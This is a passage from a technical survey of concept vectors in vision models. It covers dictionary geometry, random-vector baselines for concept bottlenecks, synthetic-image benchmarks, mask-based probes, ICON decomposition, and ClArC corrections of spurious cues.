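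Suppose the hue with angle θ adds (cos θ, sin θ) to the embedding. A dictionary with non-negative coefficients can represent every hue exactly with the four vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), using at most two at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, meaning that a small, fixed group of vectors spans the whole surface. A dictionary could instead have 36 vectors spaced 10 degrees apart and use only the nearest one, with a squared error below 1%, which they call tiling. In practice they often found a mixture of the two, called dilution, in which many redundant vectors are active and few have a clear meaning alone.

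The rotation ambiguity also arises here. If all hues are equally common, rotating the four vectors by 45 degrees gives another dictionary that is just as accurate and sparse. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can explain why repeated training finds different vectors and why single vectors are hard to interpret. They recommend looking for groups of vectors by using statistics on which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On artificial data with known surfaces, this method recovered the correct groups and shapes.

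Their evidence from a trained network comes from the language model Llama 3.1, where days of the week lie on a loop and colours on a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from one day to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects its output. They do not claim that every network is a sum of such surfaces. For vision, Uselis and colleagues found that the vectors for the values of an ordered or continuous concept typically lay within four dimensions, and often within two, which allows for a curve but does not establish one. In one example using DINOv3 and images of simple shapes, changes in size and horizontal position each moved the embedding along a nearly constant direction.

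These results are compatible with the additive structure that Uselis and colleagues derive. Their theorem requires the contributions of different concepts to sum, but its proof covers only concepts with two values, and two points always lie on a line. An encoder can therefore have a single direction for "striped or plain" while representing hue as a circle. If a small set of concept vectors includes only one for hue, that vector can measure, for example, where an image's hue falls between red and the opposite hue on the circle, but it cannot distinguish the two hues halfway between them.

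## Experiments on synthetic images with known concepts

Nobody can list every concept in a photograph, so a concept vector fitted to photographs can't be checked against a complete set of labels. With synthetic images, the researcher chooses the concepts before drawing the picture, so every label is correct, any combination of concepts can appear, and the rule that connects concepts to classes is known. The direction of a concept inside the encoder still has to be estimated, but the true labels make the estimate much more reliable. Schmalwasser and colleagues used such images to find out how often a post-hoc concept bottleneck classifies well even though its concept vectors are wrong.

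### Why random vectors classify well

In the example of stripes and water, an image with one unit of stripes and two units of water has the embedding (2.2, 1.6). Two arbitrary vectors, r₁ = (1, 0.5) and r₂ = (1, −2), have dot products of 3 and −1 with this embedding. The first score equals the amount of stripes plus the amount of water, and the second equals the amount of stripes minus the amount of water. Their average is 1, the amount of stripes in the image, and for the image without stripes the average is 0. A final layer that gives each score a weight of 0.5 therefore recovers the amount of stripes exactly, even though neither score measures stripes alone.

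The general construction assumes that the embeddings lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions. Each embedding is then x = Uz, where z holds m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Put K random vectors in the rows of a matrix P, so that the scores are c = Px = PUz. If the entries of P come from a Gaussian distribution and K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1. Its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ then recovers z from the scores, which gives

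x = U(PU)⁺c

If a classifier on the raw embedding computes Gx, a classifier on the random scores can produce the same outputs with the weights GU(PU)⁺. Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns random projections that nearly preserve distances. The number of random vectors required grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the embedding's number of dimensions. More strongly curved surfaces require more vectors, and undoing the projection may then take a nonlinear classifier.

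To test this, the researchers drew random vectors, scaled them to length 1, froze them and trained only a linear classifier on the scores. They used a CLIP encoder and CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of small photographs. Accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier on the raw embeddings. Bottlenecks of the same size did only slightly better with meaningful concepts, which came from Broden (images with annotated textures, parts and objects), a database of common knowledge, or GPT-3.5. The pattern was similar on CUB's birds and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The set-up resembles the one in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which reproduced most but not all of the original PCBM results.

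The comparison shows that the learned vectors would be about as accurate even if they were meaningless, though it doesn't show that they are. A paper that reports accuracy should therefore also report the accuracy of an equal number of random vectors. This baseline is weaker for small sets, as it was with Yan and colleagues' 64 random words, but what counts as small depends on the task, and for simple images even ten random vectors can be enough for a strong baseline.

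### Coloured shapes and a correct rule

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) introduces a configurable set of images called Elements. Each image contains four objects on a plain background. Each object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and varies in size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus sign) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). The paper's network has 69 classes, one for every combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". To classify the images correctly, it has to represent all ten concepts and which of them belong to the same object.

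Schmalwasser and colleagues froze a small convolutional network trained in this way and gave it an easier task. Each new image contains one object, and its class is one of the 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 full combinations. They fitted ten concept vectors from various sources and measured the following for each set:

- how often the concept scores give the right answer about colour, shape and texture
- the cosine similarity with a reference direction, which is the vector they obtain by training on the whole task dataset with the true labels
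- the accuracy of a final classifier trained on the concept scores
- the accuracy of a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule, so that "red", "striped" and "square" together always mean "red striped square"

The fixed rule is the best test of the concept scores among these, because it isn't trained to compensate for bad ones. The first four rows of the table use correct labels and vary the kind of image, and the last four use task images with imperfect labels.

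| Source of the vectors | Agreement with training labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Cosine with reference | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 0.97 | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 0.57 | 100% | 85% |
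| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 0.47 | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 0.05 | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 0.05 | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 0.02 | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, but the accuracy of the correct rule ranges from 100% down to 4%, which is close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. The first row rules out the encoder as the cause, because there ten linear scores can represent all the concepts on these images.

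The baseline for concept accuracy is 70%, because every image shows three of the ten concepts and answering "absent" every time is right for the other seven. The vectors learned from abstract patterns recognised held-out patterns 98% of the time, but on the task they scored only seven points above this baseline. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries, produced vectors with 85% concept accuracy. But the rule requires colour, shape and texture to be correct all at once, so errors on single concepts add up quickly.

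The second row looks contradictory because concept accuracy is exactly 70% while rule accuracy is 99%. The likely reason is the threshold. Several striped objects produce a stronger signal than one, so a threshold learned from them may be too high for a single object, and the answer is then always "absent". The cosine of 0.97 suggests that the direction itself is fine. If the rule compares the scores for red, green and blue with one another, a threshold that is too high for all of them does not lower rule accuracy. Low concept accuracy can therefore mean either a wrong vector or just a wrong threshold, which need different fixes.

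Good concept vectors don't guarantee that the trained classifier uses them as intended, either. The researchers also measured information leakage, which is information in the concept scores beyond the concepts themselves. The trained classifier exploited such information even with the vectors from the first row. Changing the score for "striped" by hand in such a model might therefore not have the effect the name suggests.

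### Vectors learned from other images

In the first four rows, the labels are correct, and what varies is the distance between the training images and the task. This is the usual situation when someone learns "striped" from a texture collection and applies it to animals. A standard result on transferring classifiers between datasets limits the damage:

error on the task ≤ error on the training images + ½d + λ

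The quantity d, called the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers of the given kind can differ between the two collections. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single vector can have on the two collections.

Computing d exactly is difficult, so Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a linear classifier that tries to tell from an embedding which collection an image belongs to. If its error rate is e, then

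d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

A discriminator that guesses at random has e = 0.5, which gives d = 0. One that is wrong 10% of the time gives d = 1.6, and a perfect one gives d = 2. Computing the estimate requires only two sets of images, with no concept labels for the task images.

Across all pairings of the four Elements collections, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error from one collection to the other. The abstract patterns were the most distant from the rest and transferred worst. For photographs, the researchers paired CUB with Broden, matching "bill" with "beak" and "upperparts" with "body", and found a correlation above 0.85. This evidence is weaker because two collections give only four pairings, two of which pair a collection with itself. In the other two, the positive examples came from one collection and the negative examples from the other, so a probe can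 separate them by photographic style instead of by the concept.

The estimate is more useful for ranking collections than for guaranteeing a low error. With a perfect discriminator, ½d equals 1 and the upper bound on the error is 100%, which is uninformative. When embeddings are long, a linear classifier can often separate two collections easily, even if their differences are unrelated to the concept.

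The researchers treat λ as negligible because "striped" means the same thing in both collections. But one linear vector also has to detect the concept in both. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the direction from dry to wet seldom carried over between kinds of picture. For a concept like that, λ could be large, and we couldn't tell from the discriminator.

### Label errors that follow the embedding

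The last four rows use images from the task itself, so the problem lies in the labels. Wrong labels can ruin a vector if the errors follow a pattern that the encoder can detect, even though a larger number of errors without such a pattern can be harmless.

Suppose a model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. A vector for water is then the easiest way to predict those labels, and more images of the same kind will only make that vector more precise. If someone instead flips labels at random, no property of the images predicts the mistakes, so they average out.

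For the linear probes used here, the condition can be stated exactly. Training stops when the average product of the prediction error and each entry of the embedding is zero. Let δₖ be the given label for concept k minus the true one. The vector learned from the given labels is also optimal for the true labels if

E[δₖxⱼ] = 0 for every entry xⱼ of the embedding

where E is the average over images. Perfect labels satisfy this, and so do imperfect ones whose errors are unrelated to the embedding.

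Random flips do not quite satisfy this condition, because a flip can only lower a label of 1 and only raise a label of 0, but they are still harmless. With 25% of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent, or 0.25 + 0.5t for a true label t. A least-squares probe fitted to enough such labels therefore has the same direction as one fitted to the true labels, at half the length, and 0.5 is still the right threshold. This explains the row with random errors, where the vectors agree with 98% of the true labels but only 75% of their training labels, which is the best possible when 25% are flipped at random.

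Schmalwasser and colleagues found many significant correlations between the embedding's entries and the errors in labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO. They found no more than chance would produce when the errors were random flips. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but failed to detect many other concepts, which the researchers attribute to its training on natural images. All three models also made systematic errors on the first 50 attributes of CUB, so the problem isn't confined to geometric shapes.

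The researchers propose choosing between labelling models by average correlation. On Elements, it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the preferred choice. But the correct rule was right 4% of the time with Grounding DINO's labels, 54% with CLIP's and 78% with DINOv3's, which reverses the ranking. The methods that turned these labels into vectors also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Even so, differences of about 0.01 in average correlation are a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

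### Accurate readings from a nearly perpendicular vector

With random label errors, the learned vectors reached a concept accuracy of 98%, but their cosine similarity with the reference direction was only 0.02. This is among the lowest similarities in the table, so cosine similarity does not measure a vector's quality.

Two vectors can give the same readings and still be almost perpendicular if the embeddings leave some directions unused. Suppose the second entry of the embedding is 0 for every image in the task. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 50) then have the same dot product with every embedding, but the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√(1 + 50²) ≈ 0.02. Even correct labels can't determine the second entry of the vector. Gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value, because each step adds a combination of embeddings, all of which have a 0 there.

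Schmalwasser and colleagues don't explain the low value. Pictures of a single shape on a plain background probably leave most directions in the activation space almost unused, which is a plausible cause. Nicolson and colleagues, whose network design Schmalwasser and colleagues follow, join the activations at all positions and channels into one long vector. After three layers with 64 channels, a 256-pixel image would give a vector of 65,536 numbers if each layer halves its height and width.

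All four rows with imperfect labels have a cosine of 0.05 or less, whether the correct rule succeeds 98% of the time or 4%. Cosine similarity therefore does not indicate quality in that half of the table. It is more informative in the other half, where the same procedure produced all the vectors. The reference is a trained probe, so a high cosine shows agreement with a good reading direction but does not test the writing direction. Using (1, 50) to add a concept to an embedding would move the embedding far from any real image.

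### Collages of four objects

The Elements experiment tests vectors fitted with labels. For unsupervised methods, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Soft Identifiability Benchmark, which tests whether a dictionary has a separate vector for each object in a set of collages. Its twelve datasets cover themes such as gems, birds, playing cards and cocktails. For each theme, an image generator produced 9 to 20 different objects, and a program placed four of them in each collage. There are 2,000 collages for training and 2,000 for testing.

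A frozen encoder turns every collage into one embedding, and each method learns exactly as many vectors as there are objects. The score for an object j is

accuracyⱼ = the highest value of P((zᵢ > t) = yⱼ) over all vectors i and thresholds t

where yⱼ indicates whether the object is in the collage and zᵢ is the coefficient of vector i. In other words, the test looks for the single vector that best detects the emerald, say, and reports how often it is right. The table shows the average over objects and datasets, with the lowest and highest results among four encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer trained on class labels):

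| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convex NMF (vectors are averages of embeddings) | 76% |
| K-means | 76–77% |
| PCA | 80–83% |
| ICA | 81–84% |
| Semi-NMF (only the coefficients must be non-negative) | 83–84% |
| ReLU SAE | 80–82% |
| TopK SAE | 81–83% |
| Archetypal SAE | 95–96% |

Most of these scores are less impressive than they look. With c objects in a set and four in each collage, always answering "absent" for a given object is correct in a share 1 − 4/c of the collages, which is 56% for 9 objects and 80% for 20. A vector that merges two objects can score higher still. Suppose a set has 20 gems, and one vector is active whenever the emerald or the ruby is present. As a detector for emeralds, it is wrong only when the ruby appears without the emerald, which happens in (16/20) × (4/19) ≈ 17% of collages. Its accuracy is therefore 83% for each gem, although it cannot tell them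 apart. The test also allows the same vector to be matched to two objects, so a dictionary full of merged vectors could still score in the low eighties.

The archetypal SAE did clearly better, with accuracies from 89% to 98% across the twelve datasets on DINOv2 embeddings. Its single coefficients detect the objects well, so the embeddings do contain information about which objects are present. The program chooses the objects almost independently, and their presence is far from Gaussian, so ICA should recover them if the embedding is a sum of object vectors and little else. ICA may have failed because the embeddings also vary with the arrangement of the collage, or because they are not really sums.

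Fel and colleagues suggest that a method that does well on the benchmark has the right built-in assumptions. The archetypal SAE's restriction to averages of real embeddings may suit these collages particularly well. If the embeddings are centred first, the average embedding of all collages with an emerald is proportional to the difference of class means for "emerald". An archetypal SAE can use this average as a concept direction, and it is a good one when the objects are evenly mixed. But convex NMF has a similar restriction and scored lowest, so the restriction alone cannot explain the result.

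### Adding the correlations that simple scenes lack

Photographs are harder than these collages in several ways. Nobody knows how many concepts photographs contain, so the dictionary can't be set to the right size. Some of those concepts, such as "striped", are properties that look different on a fish than on a shirt, whereas each gem in a collage is a separate object with a fixed appearance. Most importantly, the objects in a collage appear together no more often than chance, so nothing in the data would lead a method to merge two concepts, as it might merge sky with clouds. The archetypal SAE's advantage might shrink on photographs where the average picture of the sky also contains clouds.

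Researchers can build such correlations into synthetic images. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally common. In the second, only triangles can be red, though triangles can have other colours. In the third, every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle. They then fitted CAVs and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle". They found no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept.

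Even the balanced version had some mixing. The vectors for red, green and blue had negative cosine similarities with one another, because an object with one of these colours cannot have another. The vector for "red" therefore partly measures "not green" and "not blue". The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, and Nicolson and colleagues expect it to be less common in photographs, where concepts are rarely mutually exclusive in this way.

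They also examined how correlation affects the TCAV score, which measures how often a class score rises along a concept vector. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the balanced version, only these two concepts had high scores across several layers. In the second version, "red" also had a high score. The researchers conclude that the score is misleading, since the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably didn't rely on red.

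That conclusion is not certain, because the network may have learned a different rule from the one used to assign the labels. In the second version, every red object is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes on these images. The high score for "red" could therefore be an error in the vector or a correct description of the network. Testing the network on striped red squares, which this version never contains, would help distinguish the two.

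## Checks against annotated photographs

Researchers can't freely recombine the concepts in a photograph, but they can use large collections of photographs that people have annotated. Some annotations are labels for a whole image, such as "necktie". Others are masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. Masks let researchers check whether a vector for "car" responds to the car or to the road underneath it.

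### Probes that have never seen the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without any example of its concept. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images. For "horse", the procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary logistic probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
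2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples and the original 50 horse-free images as its negative ones.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe was trained only on pictures that the first one misclassified as horse pictures, perhaps because they show a pasture. Averaged over the 148 concepts, these second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

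Features other than the labelled object are enough to detect it with 74% accuracy in ordinary photographs. A probe accuracy of 75% or 80% under similar conditions is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the vector represents its concept.

These results do not show that most of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background. Most horse photographs contain both a horse and a typical setting, so two probes can agree on them while using different cues. The false positives may also resemble the object itself. For example, a van mistaken for a car has wheels and shiny metal, which are reasonable evidence for a car. The ordinary vectors also capture something of their concepts, since moving the network's activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

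The cosine of 0.62 is harder to interpret, because the way the researchers selected images makes the two vectors similar. The activations have far more dimensions than there are training images, and the first probe classifies all its training images correctly, including the 50 negative ones. It also classifies all 50 false positives as positive, since the researchers chose them for that reason. The first probe's vector therefore separates the second probe's training images perfectly, whatever that vector represents. The training images for "sink" and "toilet" were not linked in this way, so the similarity between those two vectors is not a fair baseline.

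### What the vectors for "car" and "building" respond to

To see what the vectors had picked up, the researchers generated images whose activations point as closely as possible along a vector. The images for "car" contained vegetation and pieces of road. The false-positive vector for "car" produced similar features. Writing v for the ordinary vector and u for the false-positive one, both of length 1, the researchers removed the shared part:

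v′ = v − (u·v)u

The vegetation and road were then much less prominent.

They also split each probe's score by position. The score is a sum over all channels and positions of the activations, plus a constant b. With H × W positions, the contribution of position (h, w) is

φ(h, w) = b/(HW) + Σ_c v(c, h, w) z(c, h, w)

where z holds the activations and c runs over the channels. These contributions add up exactly to the score, so they can serve as a map of where the evidence comes from. For "car", the evidence was often near the wheels and the road. For "building", it was often in an upper corner of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the probe checks for sky to find out whether the photograph was taken outdoors. A plain sky detector should respond to the whole sky, however, so they suggest that the network also encodes position, through the padding it adds at the image border.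 The photographs that score highest for a vector are less likely to reveal such a habit, because they may simply look like good pictures of buildings.

### Probes fitted to masks

A probe can instead learn from masks. The researchers shrink each mask to the size of the activation map and train the weights so that the evidence at each position, excluding the constant, predicts whether the object is there. For "car", the vector responded to shiny metal across the whole car and less to the road. The response was better localised, but a vector for shiny metal still doesn't represent the concept of a car. Mask-based probes also tended to favour textures over distinctive parts such as wheels.

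Another change forces a probe to use the same weights at every position. This made probes much less likely to rely on an upper corner, but it did not eliminate the habit. The researchers also averaged the ordinary and mask-based vectors. They then compared the vectors on three measures besides accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random image that lacks the concept.
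- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence that falls inside the object's mask.
- Robustness is 1 minus the average of |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖, where Δ is the change in the activations after an edit that should leave the concept intact. The edits were flipping the image, removing colour, adding noise and replacing the background.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
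|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of class means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-based | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Average of ordinary and mask-based | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Ordinary, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mask-based, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

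With new backgrounds, even the best probe was only about 11 points better than guessing. Some of this drop may come from the threshold. A cut-out horse on a random background looks unnatural, so its score may shift even if it is still higher than the scores of similar pictures without a horse. Measuring AUROC on the edited images would separate the effect of the threshold from poorer ranking. Using the same weights everywhere improved both kinds of accuracy for every type of probe, so it seems a sensible default for objects.

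The segmentation score depends on object size, because a map that spreads evidence evenly over the image would get a score equal to the fraction of the image the object covers. So the score is mainly useful for comparing vectors on the same images.

Robustness is informative only for vectors that have already been shown to detect the concept, because a random vector would also have high robustness. For a standard 224-pixel image, this layer has 2,048 channels at 49 positions, or 100,352 numbers. The average absolute cosine between a random vector and any fixed change is therefore √(2/(π × 100,352)) ≈ 0.0025, so a random vector would have a robustness of about 0.997, which is higher than that of any vector in the table.

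The best method also depends on the amount of training data. As the number of examples per class rose from 10 to 250, ordinary and mask-based probes kept improving, while the difference of class means did well at first and then stopped improving. One horse on a beach among a hundred horses on grass hardly changes the class mean, but a probe can move its boundary to fit it.

### Beards, neckties and the cost of right angles

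A vector can also respond to another concept on the list, as the CelebA vectors for "beard" and "necktie" did before Erogullari and colleagues added a penalty that pushes vectors toward being perpendicular. On a VGG16, they varied α, the weight of the penalty relative to the original loss, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became perpendicular and the average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At larger values, the average AUROC fell drastically. The penalty then outweighs the original loss, and perpendicular vectors minimize the penalty even if none of them detects its concept.

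The average also hides differences between concepts. When the researchers adjusted vectors they had already fitted, the AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean a worse vector. Beards and neckties also occur together in the test photographs, so responding to neckties somewhat raises a beard vector's AUROC. Removing the necktie part can lower the AUROC while making the vector more selective. Comparing only photographs that contain a beard or a necktie, but not both, would show whether the vector had become worse or more selective.

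Erogullari and colleagues tested selectivity more directly with artificial additions to CelebA. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. A VGG16 trained on these images learned to predict blond hair from the timestamp. When the researchers removed the component of its activations along the original timestamp vector, accuracy rose slightly on images with timestamps but dropped considerably on clean images. When they used the adjusted vector instead, the classifier was accurate on both.

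This supports the remedy for timestamps and boxes, which have little in common visually. The remedy may work less well for beards and moustaches, because they look alike and their true directions may not be perpendicular. Erogullari and colleagues also describe a version that gives chosen pairs more or less weight, which could be used to reduce the remedy's effect on such pairs.

### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

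*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation in a layer belongs to each concept, after accounting for the others, rather than examining individual directions. The method first uses partial least squares to find combinations of concepts that vary most strongly with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it fits the concepts one at a time in order of weight, and credits each only with variance that the earlier ones have not explained. Any variance left at the end counts as unexplained. The concepts include the outcome that the network predicts.

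Suppose the amounts of "beard" and "necktie", b and n, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and an activation h equals b. On its own, "necktie" explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance of h, although h depends only on "beard". ICON fits "beard" first, which explains 100% of the variance and leaves none for "necktie" to explain.

Now suppose h = b + 0.8n, so that the activation depends on both concepts. Its variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.96 = 2.6. "Beard" has the slightly higher covariance with h (1.48 against 1.40), so ICON fits it first and assigns it 1.48²/2.6 ≈ 84% of the variance. "Necktie" gets the remaining 16% even though its effect on h is almost as large, so a low score doesn't show that a concept is unimportant. Rane and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted few false alarms and the data don't determine how to divide shared variance.

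ICON produced fewer false alarms than the probes. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions without a microscope-lens artefact, then examined it with images in which the artefact was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's score for the artefact in the last two layers stayed below 1%, while the artefact's share of the probe scores rose to as much as 12%. When the researchers trained classifiers with the artefact on up to 90% of melanoma images, its share of ICON's total score for all listed concepts rose from about 0 to 43% at the output.

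In a second test, a network used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. Linear probes also pointed to body mass index and several other properties. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing, which is consistent with ICON's explanation.

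ICON differs from a fitted concept vector in that its directions correspond to combinations of concepts and its scores measure variance. A concept that changes the embedding only slightly therefore gets a low score, even if a classifier relies on it. Like a probe, ICON can also miss a concept that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

### Using vectors to correct classifiers

If a vector represents a misleading cue, removing that cue from the activations should make a classifier more reliable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on small datasets in which a cue nearly always appeared with one class. Most of these datasets had 800 training images, with only 8 for each rare combination of class and cue.

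One of the two vector-based methods they tried, P-ClArC, gives every image the same amount of the cue:

x′ = x − v(v·x) + v(v·m)

Here v is the cue's unit vector, and m is the average embedding of images without the cue. The other method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity along v. Both methods compute v from images of a single class, so the feature that defines the class stays roughly constant and has less influence on v.

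For comparison, Delzer and Bender also tested DFR, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, and CFKD, which edits images until the classifier changes its decision, then adds the edited images whose true class has not changed to the training set. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. In the first four rows, the cue matched the class in 98% of training images.

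| Task | Misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
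| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The vectors helped a lot with brightness and colour, but hardly at all with gender. Gender shows in many features at once, such as hair, beards and make-up, and a single direction may not cover them all. The image-editing method did best overall. It needs no labels for the cue, but it used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert.

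A correction can fail for reasons other than a bad vector. In another version of the cancer task, P-ClArC raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.5%, while RR-ClArC, which relies on the same kind of vector, left it at 75.1%. Choosing the settings was also unreliable because each rare group usually had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Labels for the cue are often unavailable, so Delzer and Bender also obtained them by clustering heatmaps of what the classifier used. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images this method assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, and RR-ClArC's accuracy with these labels fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. For the follicles, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, worse than with no correction.

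### Vectors that cover an object in pieces

Masks can also be used to check vectors fitted without labels. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs to DINOv2's patch embeddings of ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a class. Each dictionary had 3,072 vectors, with about 16 active per patch. For each class, they found the single vector that best detected its patches and divided that vector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by the F1 score of a linear probe. For a standard TopK SAE, this ratio averaged 57.5%.

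One reason for the gap is that a vector often covers only part of an object, leaving holes that other vectors cover. Mencattini and colleagues trace this to the SAE's loss, which sums the errors of individual patches. Shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the total, so the loss doesn't favour one vector for a whole staircase over several vectors for scattered pieces of it. Yet neighbouring patches are related, since a patch's neighbours predict its embedding better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

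Their Spatial-SAE divides each patch's coefficients into a smooth part and a local part. It estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, and the local part from whatever the smooth part fails to explain. For neighbouring patches i and j with smooth coefficients sᵢ and sⱼ, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

which favours vectors that stay active across a region. A second penalty favours local coefficients that differ between neighbours.

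This raised the score from 57.5% to 65.4%. Coefficients also followed the annotated regions more closely, with a coherence score of 25.9 instead of 15.5. But the share of variance that the dictionary explained fell from 70.4% to 52.4%, and part of the improvement may come from this alone. The number of active vectors per patch has a similar effect even in a standard SAE:

| Active vectors per patch | Standard: variance explained | Standard: F1 relative to probe | Spatial: variance explained | Spatial: F1 relative to probe |
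|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

A standard SAE with 8 active vectors and a spatial SAE with 64 both explain 61.1% of the variance. They score 58.0% and 61.0% at matching masks, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 across five training runs. The spatial SAE is clearly better at matching masks when both use the same number of active vectors, but not clearly better when both have the same reconstruction error.

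The masks also somewhat favour smooth vectors. A vector for the edges of tables would look fragmented next to a mask for "table", even if a person could recognise the concept at once.

### Labels from vision-language models

Many concept bottlenecks use labels from models that process images and text together, because annotating photographs by hand is expensive. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with existing annotations for rendered 3D shapes, CelebA faces and CUB birds. One of the models, LLaVA, answers questions about images. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over concepts:

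| Labelling model | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model was best on all three collections, and Grounding DINO's precision ranged from nearly perfect on birds to very low on simple shapes. The researchers suspect that rendered images differ too much from the models' training data. Anyone who relies on such labels should check a sample from their own images. Whether the remaining errors follow a pattern also can't be seen from these averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues found systematic errors in Grounding DINO's labels for birds too.

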